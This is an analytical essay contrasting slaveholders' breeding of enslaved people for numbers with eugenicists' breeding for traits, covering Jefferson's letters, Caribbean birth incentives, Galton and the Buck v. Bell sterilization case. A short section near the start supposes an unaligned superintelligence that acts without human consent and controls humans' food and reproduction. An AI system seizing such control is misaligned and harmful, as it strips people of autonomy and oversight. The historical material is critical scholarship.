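# Breeding People for Numbers and Breeding Them for Traits: Slavery, Eugenics and What an AI That Kept Humans Would Do

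## Two different aims in controlling who has children

Slaveholders in the Americas and the eugenicists of the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries both took control of other people's reproduction, but for different purposes. Slaveholders mostly wanted more children, because each child was a future laborer or a future sale. Eugenicists wanted to improve human populations, so they sought more children from some people and none from others. Thomas Jefferson, a Virginia planter and the third president of the United States, wrote down both ideas within seven years.

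Jefferson first owned people in 1764, when he was 21 and inherited 30 of them from his father. He inherited another 135 a decade later, after his marriage, according to Monticello, the museum at his former home. By January 1819 he was worried about infant deaths, as five enslaved children had died in a year. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Yancey*, he told the manager of his Poplar Forest plantation that he suspected the overseers of putting the women's field work first and leaving them too little time for their children. He reckoned that a child raised every two years brought more profit than the crop of the best laboring man, so the overseers had to learn that the women's "increase" mattered more than their labor. He added that Providence had made interest and duty coincide perfectly.

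Jefferson repeated the calculation the next year, this time to a buyer, his son-in-law, in the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Wayles Eppes*, dated June 30, 1820. He had considerable debts, and crop prices had fallen. Eppes had proposed to take enslaved people from him for the benefit of Francis, Eppes's son and Jefferson's grandson. Jefferson could not part with ten men without breaking up his plantations, so he offered twenty men, women and children in the usual proportions and argued that Francis would do better that way. He wrote that a woman who bore a child every two years was more profitable than the best man on the farm, because her child was "an addition to the capital" while what the man produced was consumed. Jefferson had reason to exaggerate to a buyer. But he had nothing to sell Yancey, and the instruction he gave Yancey reduced the field work done for him, so he probably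 believed the figure. Soon afterwards, in an *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to John Wayles Eppes*, he agreed to take Eppes's money as a loan and repay it with interest in enslaved people two years later.

Jefferson discussed the other idea in 1813, in his correspondence with John Adams, the second president. Adams had quoted the Greek poet Theognis on breeding. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Adams*, Jefferson read the lines as a reproach to people who breed their livestock from the finest males but themselves marry the vicious, the ugly or the old for money and position. He had no doubt that giving the best man a harem of well-chosen women would improve people as it improves animals, since moral and physical qualities passed "in a certain degree from father to son". His objection was political. He expected people to oppose any such "privileged Solomon" in the name of "the equal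 rights of men", which would leave society with whatever talent ordinary marriages happened to produce. Most of the letter describes what he wanted instead: free local schools, a yearly choice of the best pupils for further education at public expense, and elections in which citizens would pick out the able. These measures select among people who already exist, without restricting anyone's right to become a parent.

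When Jefferson considered selective mating in 1813, he had in mind people who could assert their rights and refuse. His profit calculation concerned people he owned, who had no such protection. His stated objection would not have stopped him from choosing the parents at Poplar Forest, yet he did not propose this in his letters of 1819 and 1820. He wanted the women already there to have children, and he wanted the children to live. Gordon-Reed (2026), in *Jefferson Divided*, describes a larger contradiction that includes this one. Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal and believed himself to be antislavery, yet he enslaved hundreds of people over his life.

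The two aims were not entirely separate. In *Excerpt from Notes on the State of Virginia Query XIV* (1785), Jefferson observed that people consider beauty in the breeding of horses and dogs and asked why they do not "in that of man". The question is part of a long argument that Black people were inferior to whites in looks and probably in reason. He ended the argument by demanding that anyone freed from slavery be sent away to prevent intermarriage. He was thinking about heredity in enslaved people, but he used it as a reason to keep two populations apart and did not suggest choosing parents within either of them.

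### How many, or whose

Here, *keeper* means whoever controls the reproduction of others, whether a slaveholder, a state, an animal breeder or a machine. A keeper *breeding for numbers* wants more children to be born and to survive, regardless of who their parents are. Survival is part of the definition because children's deaths prompted Jefferson to write to Yancey. A keeper *breeding for traits* wants some characteristic to become more or less common, and so cares whose child is born. "Breeding" is an ugly word to use of people, but keepers used it themselves. Jefferson wrote of "a breeding woman" in one letter and of "breeders" in two others.

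A 1662 law explains why the first question came so easily to a Virginia planter. Under English common law, a child normally took the father's status. The Virginia assembly reversed this to settle doubts about the children of Englishmen and Black women. Its act, reprinted in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother*, made every child born in the colony bond or free according to the mother's condition. From then on, the owner of a woman also owned her children, even if he was their father.

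In March 1807 Jefferson, as president, signed the other relevant law, which banned bringing enslaved people into the United States from January 1, 1808. DocsTeach's *Act Prohibiting the Importation of Slaves* explains that slavery and the domestic sale of people remained legal, and that the foreign trade continued illegally. Even when the authorities caught a ship, the captives on board were often still brought into the country and enslaved. Teaching Legal History's *Act Prohibiting Importation of Slaves* adds that the domestic trade became more important after the ban. A planter who wanted more enslaved workers could now lawfully get them only through births among the people he or another owner already enslaved. Both of Jefferson's letters about profitable mothers date from this period.

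Eugenics came much later. The English scientist Francis Galton named it in 1883, and in the early twentieth century governments in the United States, Germany and elsewhere adopted eugenic laws and policies, including compulsory sterilization.

### Four marks

Keepers seldom announce which aim they hold, and some hold both. Four features of what they do help to tell the aims apart.

One way to tell the two aims apart is to check whether a keeper bars particular people from having children because of their traits. Jefferson's imagined harem would have excluded nearly all men and any woman who was not chosen, while his orders to Yancey excluded no one. The exclusion has to be selective, because a keeper may also stop all births, regardless of the parents' traits. Jefferson wrote in the *Notes*, for example, that Roman masters confined enslaved men and women in separate quarters because raising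 a child cost more than buying one.

Choosing the sire is at least half the work of breeding animals, since one male can have a great many offspring, and Jefferson's 1813 scheme begins with selecting "the best male". Under the rule of 1662, a slaveholder lost nothing by not knowing who had fathered a child. Indifference to fathers is therefore good evidence of breeding for numbers, but interest in them is weaker evidence of breeding for traits, because an owner might have other reasons to know which couples lived together.

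The most informative of the four is probably how much a keeper would value an unremarkable extra child. This is one case of the *value of one more person*, which is what an additional person adds to the keeper's goals, minus the resources that person uses. An ordinary child is a gain to someone breeding for numbers but not to someone breeding for traits, for whom the child may even be a loss if it takes up room or goes on to have ordinary children of its own.

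Jefferson wrote to Yancey of the profit from a child *raised*, but he thought a newborn was worth very little. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Jared Sparks*, he put the value of a newborn in 1824 at about 12½ dollars, so little that he thought owners would probably give infants up for nothing. In the same letter he valued enslaved people of all ages at an average of 200 dollars each. He was arguing for a plan that required owners to surrender newborns, so he had a reason to guess low, just as he had a reason to guess high when he was bargaining with Eppes. Still, the two claims can both be true. A newborn might die, and would need years of food and clothing before doing any work, so most of the value came later. The value of one more person therefore depends on the age at which the keeper counts it and on the cost of raising the person to that age.

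The last point of comparison is what the keeper writes down. Jefferson listed births and deaths in a plantation ledger called the Farm Book. For 1776, in *Thomas Jefferson's Farm Book, page 26*, he entered ten births, eight of them under the mother's name alone. The entries give the farm and sometimes the month or day. One, for example, lists "Maria (Cate's) Shadwell" and October. On the *Farm Book, page 28*, which covers 1777 and 1778, he named the mother in all eleven births and the father in six. One of these children, born to Ned and Phoebe in August 1777 and dead by October, is listed as "Anon." Across the three years, Jefferson recorded 21 births, naming the mother every time and the father in eight cases. He noted nothing about the health, size, looks or abilities of any child or parent.

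A slaveholder could have kept such judgments in his head, but Jefferson recorded ancestry where it mattered to him. The *Farm Book, page 29*, lists his losses from the British invasion of 1781, with 59 cattle, 30 sheep and 60 hogs on the same page as the names of enslaved people who had died or "joined enemy". He also listed "blooded" mares, meaning mares of good pedigree, but used no comparable word for any of the people.

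### Keepers who want fewer

A keeper can also aim to hold numbers steady or reduce them. Roman slave masters did this, if Jefferson's account is right. He told the story to make American slavery look mild by comparison, so it should be treated with some caution, but the economic logic is sound. Where buying an adult costs less than raising a child, a keeper who thinks only of money will prevent births. A limit on total numbers, whatever the traits of those born, is a *population ceiling*.

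Jefferson himself wanted to reduce the country's enslaved population to nothing. In the letter to Sparks, a New England editor, he first considered buying and deporting all of the million and a half people then enslaved in the United States over 25 years, during which their number would double. Compensating owners at 200 dollars a head would take 600 million dollars, and transport and supplies another 300 million, which together came to 36 million a year. He thought that impossible. He proposed instead to free only the children born from then on. They would stay with their mothers until their work was worth their keep, go into "industrious occupations", and leave the country when they were old enough, probably for Haiti. At 12½ dollars each, the compensation fell to 37½ million. Fifty ships in constant use could carry off a yearly increase of 60,000, while the older generation died in the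 ordinary course of nature until its "final disappearance". He foresaw "some scruples of humanity" about taking infants from their mothers, but dismissed them.

Applied to the enslaved population alone, the four marks indicate an aim about numbers. The plan barred no one from having children, did not consider who the fathers were and ranked no infant above another; it only set the ceiling at zero. For the country as a whole, the same plan decided by race whose descendants would live there, which is much closer to the second aim. Anyone applying the marks therefore has to specify the population first.

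### A keeper that is not human

The same two questions apply to a keeper that does not exist yet, an unaligned superintelligence. A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, including planning, research and persuasion. It is *unaligned* if its goals are not the ones its developers intended. This could happen by accident, because developers shape a system's behavior through training and cannot simply write in its goals and confirm that it has them. People ask what such a system would do with humanity because it might be capable enough to act without human consent, much as Jefferson could act without the consent of the women at Poplar Forest. What happened to people would then depend on whether living humans served the system's goals, interfered with them or had no effect on them.

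Much of the worry about superintelligence concerns extinction, but an AI might also keep some humans alive. If it controlled their food, space and medicine, it could decide how many people were born and perhaps who their parents were. It could use that power badly without hating anyone. Jefferson wanted the enslaved infants at Poplar Forest to live and gave orders to keep them alive. He credited Providence with making his interest agree with their survival, but the two agreed because a living child was worth more to him than it cost to raise. Depending on its goals, an AI could find every additional human worth raising, or only a few with particular traits, or none.

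## How slaveholders bred for numbers

Historians disagree about how common slave breeding was, partly because they use the term differently. In *Slave Breeding*, the economic historian Richard Sutch (1986) defined it as owners' interference in the sexual lives of the people they enslaved, with the intent and the result of increasing the number of children born. His definition doesn't mention the children's size, strength or looks, so it describes breeding for numbers. Pritchett (2017), reviewing *The American Slave Coast*, a history by Ned and Constance Sublette, compared two other usages. The Sublettes' "slave-breeding industry" includes everyone who profited from the enslavement of children at birth. Pritchett thought this useless, since it would make every slaveholder a breeder. By his account, most scholars reserve the term for the methods used to breed livestock, and find little evidence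 of slave breeding in that sense. Sutch's definition falls between the two, since it requires an owner to have interfered but counts rewards for new mothers as well as forced matings.

### What a child was worth

The incentive began with Virginia's rule of 1662, which other Southern colonies soon copied. A woman's owner could put her children to work, and some owners did so early. *Fertility control, shared nurturing, and dual exploitation* (West and Shearer, 2017) begins with the account of Cato Carter, a formerly enslaved man whom the federal Works Progress Administration (WPA) interviewed in the 1930s. Carter remembered carrying thread as a young boy to mothers who had to spin while they nursed. A woman who spun less than seven or eight cuts of thread a day was whipped. Every morning the babies had to go to the big house so that the white family could check whether they were properly dressed,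 because, Carter explained, there was "money tied up in" them.

An owner could also sell the child. Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, estimated from census figures that more than a tenth of the enslaved people in the exporting states were forced to move to other states between 1850 and 1860. The exporting states were mostly in the upper South and along the Atlantic coast. Estimates of the share moved by professional traders range from about 50 to 70 percent. The median age at sale was 16.

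Slaveholders could also use children as security for loans. The Sublettes' book, outlined in the blog post *A History of the Slave-Breeding Industry in the United States*, stresses this use of people as collateral. Even an owner who never sold or mortgaged anyone grew richer, because each surviving child raised the market value of the people he held.

In *The Economics of American Negro Slavery*, Evans (1962) treated enslaved people as capital goods, and enslaved women as capital goods that produced more capital goods. By the census figures he collected, the enslaved population of the United States grew from 1.19 million in 1810 to 3.95 million in 1860, almost entirely after lawful imports ended.

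### How owners tried to get more births

Some owners tried to make enslaved women have children earlier and closer together. Half of enslaved mothers had their first child within two or three years of becoming fertile, and they started about two years earlier than white southern women. Sutch thought this supported the direct evidence that owners encouraged early marriage. He also suspected that owners hurried mothers to wean their infants so the women could return to the fields. Breast-feeding delays the return of fertility, so early weaning would also have brought the next pregnancy closer.

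Other owners offered rewards to mothers or threatened women who had too few children, and some carried out the threats. Historians have found evidence of this in southern newspapers and plantation manuscripts, and formerly enslaved people described it too. Owners sometimes broke up marriages that produced no children or forced new partners on childless women. Women without children were also more likely to be sold, according to West and Shearer. A few former slaves remembered owners who chose fathers for their strength, but owners could use most of these measures on any couple.

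Mary Gaffney told her WPA interviewer that her master had made her marry a man she hated. When she would not let the man touch her, he complained to the master, who whipped her, and that night she gave in. She then secretly chewed cotton root, which enslaved women widely believed would prevent pregnancy. She had no children while she was enslaved, and the master wondered what was wrong. After slavery ended, she stayed with the same man and had five. Cotton root contains gossypol, a toxic compound that the historian Liese Perrin thinks probably worked as a contraceptive. However, the high birth rate among enslaved women suggests that chewing the root often failed to prevent pregnancy.

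Lou Smith retold her mother's story of a woman whose master had sold her first three children when they were a year or two old. When her fourth was two months old, the woman gave it something from a bottle and it died. Those who knew kept quiet, because the master would have beaten her nearly to death. A plantation ledger would probably have recorded the death like any other infant death.

The WPA interviewed people some seventy years after emancipation. Most had been young under slavery, and like Smith they often repeated what older relatives had told them. This makes it hard to say how many owners behaved like Gaffney's. Djelid (2022), in *Dey jus’ puts a man and breedin’ woman together like mules*, argues that forced reproduction entered every part of enslaved people's lives, while West and Shearer call the evidence of deliberately forced couples fairly scant. They differ partly because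 Djelid's definition includes everything from arranged marriages to rape on an owner's orders.

### Why owners wanted more women than men

Owners could also raise the number of children by changing who lived on the farm. Sutch examined 2,588 slaveholdings in the 1860 census and found that, on those with at least one woman, women outnumbered men by more than 1.2 to 1 on average, and by more than 1.3 to 1 in the selling states. Yet each group of states had about as many enslaved men as women between 15 and 39 overall. The men missing from these holdings were mostly on holdings with only one enslaved person or in work outside farming.

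Women also worked in the fields, so an owner could replace men with women and still bring in a crop. Suppose he needs 30 adults and each woman has *c* surviving children. If 15 of the adults are women, they have 15*c* children, and if 20 are, they have 20*c*, a third more. In general, with *R* women for every man, the number of children per adult is *c* × *R*/(1 + *R*).

Sutch gave these figures for farms in the exporting states with five or more women, counting children under 15 and adults from 15 to 44:

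| Women per man | Share of farms | Children per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 or fewer | 39.9% | 1.00 |
| Over 1.1, up to 1.5 | 26.6% | 1.14 |
| Over 1.5, up to 2 | 16.9% | 1.27 |
| Over 2 | 16.5% | 1.36 |

The ratio of children to adults peaked on farms with between two and three women per man, where it was more than a third higher than on balanced farms. The formula gives roughly that gain if women have the same number of children on every farm, but women on balanced farms had somewhat more children each. An owner who wanted numbers could accept fewer children per woman because he was comparing the children with all the adults he had to keep, including the men.

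Some farms could keep more women than men because a woman's husband could live on a neighboring farm, and under the 1662 rule the husband's owner had no claim to the children. For the same reason, the surplus of women on these farms cannot have made the enslaved population as a whole grow faster. It only changed which slaveholders owned the mothers and therefore their children.

Many owners may have ended up with more women than men without planning to. During the 1850s, owners in the exporting states were about 50 percent more likely to sell a teenage boy than a teenage girl, and Sutch acknowledged that the need to sell left many farms short of men. The sex ratios fit his theory, but owners who sold whoever fetched the best price could have produced them too.

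### Did high fertility need interference?

The best-known opponents of the breeding thesis were Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, whose *Time on the Cross* (1974) started a long dispute over the economics of slavery. In a passage that Sutch quotes, Engerman suggested that leaving people alone might have been the best way to raise the birth rate, "given the natural tendencies of men and women". Owners with moral scruples would have encouraged stable families, which would have had more children. The higher fertility on farms with balanced numbers of men and women supports his view. He and Fogel explained the shortage of men on other farms by arguing that it was "quite common" for husbands to live elsewhere. But Ann Patton Malone, who studied enslaved households in Louisiana, found little evidence of such marriages there.

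Fertility among enslaved women was very high. Sutch measured it as the number of children under 15 per thousand years of women's prime fertility, and got 323 in the slave-exporting states and 260 in the importing ones. The figure for South Carolina was 355. The highest he knew of in any population was 371, among women born between 1873 and 1927 on the Cocos-Keeling Islands in the Indian Ocean. He conceded that good health, ample resources and early first births might explain such rates without any interference by owners. But owners encouraged early first births, so the high rates alone don't show whether they interfered.

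Fear of force makes the two explanations even harder to separate. Sutch pointed out that a woman's best protection against an owner's interference was to marry early and have many children with her husband. Her census record would look the same whether she did this out of fear or because she wanted to.

Sutch concluded in 1986 that rearing children significantly affected the profits of slavery, that breeding practices probably made the enslaved population grow faster, and that most women probably did not suffer systematic and repeated sexual abuse. Pritchett was more reserved, noting that travelers wrote about slave breeding but none of them saw it, and that nobody knows how many owners practiced it. Owners may have kept no records because they were ashamed, or because there was little breeding to record.

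This uncertainty is mostly about the methods owners used. An owner who left couples alone because he expected them to have more children that way would not meet Sutch's definition, but he had the same goal as an owner who threatened them.

### Rearing or buying

An owner who wanted more workers did not have to want more births, because he might be able to buy adults instead. The choice comes down to an inequality. For each newborn, rearing is the better course if

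*s* × *P* / (1 + *r*)^*a* > *K* + *L*

Here *P* is the price of a worker of age *a*, *s* is the chance that a newborn lives to that age, and *r* is the yearly return the owner could earn on other investments. *K* is the expected cost of the child's upkeep until then, and *L* is the value of the work its mother misses, both discounted to the year of birth. The left side is the newborn's value to the owner, which is the discounted price he expects to receive by selling the child later, or to save by keeping the child instead of buying a worker. The child's later work needs no separate term because a buyer's price already reflects it.

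Alfred Conrad and John Meyer published the classic calculation of this kind in 1958. They based the return on buying a man on the cotton he would produce, and the return on buying a woman on her cotton and her "saleable children." Sutch reports their estimates as 4.5 to 6.5 percent for men on typical land and 7 to 8 percent for women, compared with about 6 to 8 percent for other investments. A woman's children made her at least an ordinary investment, while a man on such land was a rather poor one.

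Their estimate covers a woman's whole working life, but the inequality can also be applied to a single birth. Evans mentions a rule, accepted by many Southerners around 1850, that a prime male field hand cost $100 for every cent in the price of a pound of cotton. At 6 cents, a low but real price in 1849, a hand would cost $600. This calculation assumes that a child would sell for the same amount at 16, which is probably generous for a girl. It allows $10 a year for the child's purchased food and clothing, because Conrad and Meyer's middle estimate for an adult hand was $7 to $10, and it uses 7 percent as the return on other investments. According to *The Economics of Slavery*, a University of Texas teaching page, over half of enslaved infants died in their first year, and older children also died at twice the white rate. The calculation therefore assumes that 50 of every 100 newborns survive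 their first year and 40 reach 16.

Discounting over sixteen years cuts the 600 dollars to 203, and the 40 percent chance of survival cuts that to 81. Upkeep is 10 dollars in the first year and then 10 dollars a year for the half who are still alive, or about 56 dollars after discounting. That leaves the owner 25 dollars to cover the mother's lost work. A hand who cost 600 dollars had to bring in about 52 dollars a year to cover her own upkeep and a 7 percent return, so 25 dollars was worth nearly six months of her labor. If pregnancy and nursing took less of her working time than that, rearing the child was profitable, and more so if the child was useful before 16, as Cato Carter was.

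The result depends heavily on infant deaths. If 70 of the 100 newborns survived the first year and 60 reached 16, the margin would almost double, to 48 dollars. This helps explain why Jefferson could tell his manager to put the care of infants ahead of the women's field work and still expect a profit. The purchase price matters as much. If a 16-year-old worker cost only 300 dollars, a newborn would be worth 41 dollars under the original assumptions, which is less than its upkeep, so the owner would do better to buy even if the mother never missed a day of work.

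### When Caribbean planters began to want births

For most of the eighteenth century, British planters in the Caribbean believed that buying African adults and adolescents was cheaper than rearing enslaved children. Morgan (2006), in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, writes that they compared the two costs and chose to buy. Sheridan (1985), in *Doctors and Slaves*, thought the low price of imported people was probably the main reason deaths exceeded births in the islands. Jamaica received some 575,000 enslaved people during the century, but its enslaved population grew by only about 250,000. Planters also paid more for men than for women. Paton, in *Enslaved women and slavery before and after 1807*, sees this as a sign of how little planters cared about children, since they would also have owned any children a woman had.

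Testimony from the islands suggests that owners and managers resented losing a mother's work. James Ramsay, a clergyman on St. Kitts, wrote in 1784 that some managers were openly pleased when a woman miscarried, because she would have no child to excuse her from work. Henry Coor, a millwright in Jamaica for fifteen years, said he had often heard overseers on the estates of absent owners wish that the Black children would die. Both men were speaking against slavery, and James Tobin, a former planter, disputed Ramsay's account, describing hospital rooms for women in labor, at least a month's rest and shorter hours for nursing mothers. But even a slaveholder's own diaries show that many children died young. Thomas Thistlewood, a planter in Jamaica, recorded 121 live births over 37 years. At least 51 of the children died before they were seven, and only 15 are known to have reached that age.

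*Home-grown Slaves* (Turner, 2011) dates the change to 1788, when abolitionists' scrutiny of the British slave trade threatened the supply of captives and forced planters to consider other ways of getting workers. If planters were weighing purchase against rearing, we would expect them to have bought as many people as possible while they still could and tried to get more births for later, and they did both. British ships carried more than 400,000 Africans across the Atlantic in the 1790s, mostly to the Caribbean, more than in any other decade.

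Meanwhile the colonies began to reward births. Sheridan describes a Jamaican act of 1788 under which the owner paid the overseer 20 shillings for every child born on the estate and deducted the same amount from his taxes. A law of 1792 raised the payment to three pounds but limited it to births that increased the estate's population. It also excused women with six living children from hard labor and freed their owners from tax on them. None of these payments depended on who the parents were. In the Leeward Islands, only women who had borne their children in "faithful cohabitation" could get such an exemption. But white observers there blamed promiscuity for the low birth rate, so even this condition was meant to increase numbers.

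Letters to Lord Penrhyn, who owned estates in Jamaica but lived in Britain, show how his agents responded. In 1805 Rowland Fearon reported that he moved women to light work as soon as he saw they were pregnant. For each child who lived to one month, he gave the midwife 6 shillings and 8 pence and the mother half as much, to buy a fowl. His successor, Samuel Jeffries, wrote that the bill to abolish the slave trade meant planters would have to be "satisfied with less produce" and go easier on their workers. He was accepting a higher *L* because he could no longer count on buying more enslaved people.

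Price was not the only motive. Colonial assemblies also wanted to look humane to their critics in Britain, and some owners had encouraged births much earlier. Richard Beckford left orders in Jamaica in 1754 for warm houses for women in childbirth and light work for nursing mothers. David Ewart, who followed Jeffries on Penrhyn's estates, insisted in 1807 that he had always encouraged breeding and that abolition had nothing to do with it, though he had reason to tell his employer so. But the laws and most of the schemes came after the threat to the trade, as one would expect from the inequality.

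The schemes mostly failed. After the trade ended in 1807, Barbados was the only British colony in the Caribbean where the enslaved population grew through births. In 1814 John Shand told Penrhyn's heir that numbers on the estates were still falling. Morgan blames most of Jamaica's failure on poor food and the brutal work of growing sugar. About a third of enslaved women in the British Caribbean were childless at emancipation, compared with a tenth in the United States. On the North American mainland, births had exceeded deaths since the early eighteenth century, long before anyone banned imports. The price of buying people helps explain what owners wanted, but not how many children women had or how many of those children survived.

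Planters also undercut their own policy. Newman (2018), reviewing Sasha Turner's *Contested Bodies*, explains that they wanted both more children and the most plantation work. Paton finds that the average worker in Jamaica produced more for export after 1807 than before. According to Livesay (2025), in *Elder Protest in Jamaican Slavery*, planters also drove older people harder as the slave trade ended. Many estates were deep in debt, and a debtor needs this year's sugar more than a worker sixteen years from now. In the worked example, if *r* rises from 7 to 15 percent, a newborn who would fetch 600 dollars at 16 is worth about 26 dollars at birth, while the child's upkeep costs 39 dollars.

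Jamaican planters wanted enslaved women to wean at about a year because they believed long breast-feeding held down the birth rate, but most women seem to have kept to the African custom of nursing for up to two years. Women also came to regard the exemptions from field work as rights. After 1834, when Britain replaced slavery with a period of forced "apprenticeship", many planters tried to send exempted mothers back to the cane fields. In 1836 Eliza Hall, who had ten children, refused to go. She spent seven days in solitary confinement, refused again, and received 14 days' hard labor with two sessions a day on the treadmill. Another apprentice, Nancy Cowan, spent 14 nights locked in a plantation cell for insolence, bad conduct and refusing to wean her child.

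## How eugenicists bred for and against traits

Jamaica's planters paid for births regardless of who the parents were, whereas Galton wanted money spent only on births to parents who ranked high in what he called civic worth. In *Eugenics*, Galton (1904) defined his subject as the science of "all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race" and those that develop them. In the version he printed in 1905, he hoped eugenics would one day enter the national conscience "like a new religion".

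### Galton's program

Galton set out the practical side in a 1901 lecture, reprinted in *Essays in Eugenics* (Galton, 1909). He assumed that character, energy, intellect and physical strength add up to a single quality, civic worth, and that it follows a bell curve as height does. He divided the curve into classes, with half the population in the two middle ones, R just above the average and *r* just below it. Above R came S, T and U, each one unit higher than the last, and then V, with about one person in 300. People of class X, who might found great industries or guide the nation, were much rarer.

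Exceptional parents have children who are, on average, less exceptional. Galton estimated from his figures for height that when both parents are equally far above average, their children are, on average, about two-thirds as far above it. By his calculation, if every couple had one son, 35 couples in class V would have six sons in class V, while 2,500 couples in class R would have only three sons in class V. A V couple was thus 143 times as likely as an R couple to have a V son, so Galton thought it best to concentrate on very few parents.

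He imagined universities awarding diplomas to outstanding young people, chosen by examinations, votes by their fellow students and tutors, and their family histories. The holders would receive dowries, healthy homes and help in emergencies. They would face public pressure to marry each other, and the women would marry at 21 or 22 instead of 28 or 29. He guessed that each woman of class X would then have one more son and one more daughter who reached adulthood than she would have had otherwise.

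If 100 couples in class V responded the same way, their 100 extra sons would include about 18 in class V, 29 in U and 29 in T, with none below the average, according to Galton's table. A hundred extra sons of R couples would probably include no V. Galton wanted an actuary to price the additional children of such couples to show how much the nation could reasonably spend on each marriage.

Eugenicists came to call this kind of encouragement *positive eugenics*, and the prevention of births among people they judged inferior *negative eugenics*. Britain's positive measures were far more modest than Galton's. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) counts income tax rebates for parents among the early successes of the Eugenics Education Society, founded in London in 1907. The society did not want middle-class and professional families to be worse off for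 having children. Families too poor to pay income tax gained nothing from the rebates, which therefore favored better-off parents without an explicit class restriction.

Galton thought it "far more important" to get more children from the best than fewer from the worst, but he saw no undue hardship in locking up habitual criminals so that they could not have children. Britain's Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 allowed the authorities to indefinitely confine people labeled "feeble-minded". Parliament rejected a sterilization bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89. By then many American states had been sterilizing people for years.

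### An American sterilization order

Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office on Long Island, published a model sterilization law in 1922. Courts had struck down several state sterilization laws, and others were too confusing for officials to use. His text, which Wellerstein reproduces in *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"*, applied to any "potential parent of socially inadequate offspring", whether or not the person was in an institution. A State Eugenicist would study a person's pedigree and send a written opinion to the county court. The court would hold a hearing, with a lawyer at the state's expense if necessary, and either side could ask for a jury of six, which would decide by majority vote. If the state won, the court would declare the person "cacogenic", Laughlin's legal term for someone who could pass on bad heredity, and order the operation. The State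 Eugenicist could arrest anyone who did not come willingly.

Virginia borrowed Laughlin's language for its own sterilization law in March 1924, but limited the law to inmates of state institutions and let each institution's superintendent start the process. Albert Priddy, superintendent of the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, wanted a test case before he operated on anyone under it. He chose Carrie Buck, who was 18. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) reconstructs her case from court records, board minutes and private letters.

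Buck's foster parents, Mr. and Mrs. Dobbs, asked the authorities to commit her, and in January 1924, when she was seven months pregnant, a commission found her feebleminded. She gave birth to a daughter, Vivian, in March and entered the Colony in June. Priddy put her mental age at nine, which classed her as a "moron" on the intelligence scale of the time, a grade above "imbecile".

Priddy then petitioned the Colony's board, which heard the case in September. When the Colony's lawyer, Aubrey Strode, asked Buck whether she had anything to say, she answered, "No sir, I have not, it is up to my people." The board decided that "by the laws of heredity" she would probably have socially inadequate children, and ordered her sterilization.

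Her guardian, whom the state paid, appealed to the county court. Strode, who had drafted the Virginia law, called eleven witnesses. Seven of them had never met Buck or would not give an opinion on her mind. Laughlin, who never examined her, sent a deposition based on what Priddy had told him by letter. Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, called no witnesses. He was a boyhood friend of Strode's and a former member of the Colony's board, where he had voted for earlier sterilizations. While the litigation was still under way, he and Strode appeared before the board and reported that the case was in excellent shape for the Supreme Court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead meant to lose.

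Virginia's highest court upheld the order in 1925, and the United States Supreme Court did so by eight votes to one in May 1927. In *Buck v. Bell*, Holmes (1927) wrote for the majority that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". He praised how carefully the law protected patients, and ended, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." J. H. Bell, who had succeeded Priddy at the Colony, operated on Buck on October 19.

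Holmes was wrong about at least two of the three generations. Buck's school had promoted her normally up to the sixth grade, and in her last full year there a teacher called her work and conduct very good. The evidence against Vivian was a social worker's remark that she seemed "not quite normal" at seven months. She later made her school's honor roll and died of an infectious disease at eight. Less is known about Buck's mother, Emma, but even Priddy had not called her an imbecile. Buck said decades later that she became pregnant when Mrs. Dobbs's nephew raped her in the summer of 1923, while Mrs. Dobbs was away. Committing Buck protected the Dobbs family's reputation.

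None of this came out at the trial. Strode argued that heredity ran from Emma to Carrie to Vivian and left out Vivian's father, who had supplied half her genes. Under Laughlin's definition, courts also had to disregard the other parent's heredity. Indifference to fathers is usually a sign of breeding for numbers, but it was also part of this program of negative eugenics. A keeper needs to know who the sires are in order to choose them, but not in order to stop a woman from having any children.

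Virginia sterilized more than 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972. Lombardo puts the total for the United States at 60,000, Wellerstein at over 64,000, and the introduction to a teaching edition of Holmes's opinion at almost 70,000, including about 20,000 in California. North Carolina, one of the southern states that sterilized many Black women, kept its program until 1977. Germany's 1933 law shared much of its language with Virginia's because both drew on Laughlin's model. According to Wellerstein, the Nazi state sterilized many hundreds of thousands of people, and Heidelberg University gave Laughlin an honorary degree in 1936.

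### When a child counted as a cost

The Virginia program was also meant to save money. Priddy had been warning since 1911 that the state would soon be unable to support its growing number of "defectives". In September 1923 the governor told the state hospital board that Virginia's finances were critical, and the board endorsed sterilization. It expected that sterilized patients could leave the crowded institutions and "become producers and not propagate their kind". Holmes repeated the argument in his opinion.

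Priddy said at the trial that so many households wanted servants that he could have placed about half of his young women of average intelligence, but he had stopped placing them because they so often came back pregnant. After her operation, Buck went to work for a family in Bland, Virginia. The Colony still controlled her and could have taken her back at once if anyone had complained about her behavior.

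A century earlier in Virginia, Jefferson had told his manager that enslaved women's children were worth more to him than the mothers' labor. Priddy wanted women's labor and saw their children as an obstacle to it. Both men were considering what one more person would be worth, but Jefferson would own the child and everything it earned. Virginia would have no claim to Vivian Buck's earnings, and it expected her to earn little and need the state's support for life.

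Eugenicists counted some poor children as a net gain. Galton cited the statistician William Farr, who had taken the expected lifetime earnings of an Essex laborer's baby, subtracted the cost of keeping it in childhood and old age, and arrived at a value of five pounds. Galton thought that a baby of class X would be worth thousands by the same calculation, and that the nation would do well to buy such children if it could recognize them. He never produced figures for the lowest classes, though he called them "undesirables". Slaveholders also priced some children higher than others, but they considered nearly any child who survived to working age worth having, whereas eugenicists considered some people a net loss however long they lived.

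Breeding for traits rather than numbers affected how eugenicists thought about population size. Suppose a eugenicist favors the parents of ten out of every hundred children. If those parents have ten more children, the favored share rises to 20 in 110, or 18 percent. Preventing half of the other 90 births gives the same share, 10 in 55. Both methods improve the children's average quality equally, as the eugenicist measures it, but the first produces twice as many children, so a slaveholder breeding for numbers would never have chosen the second.

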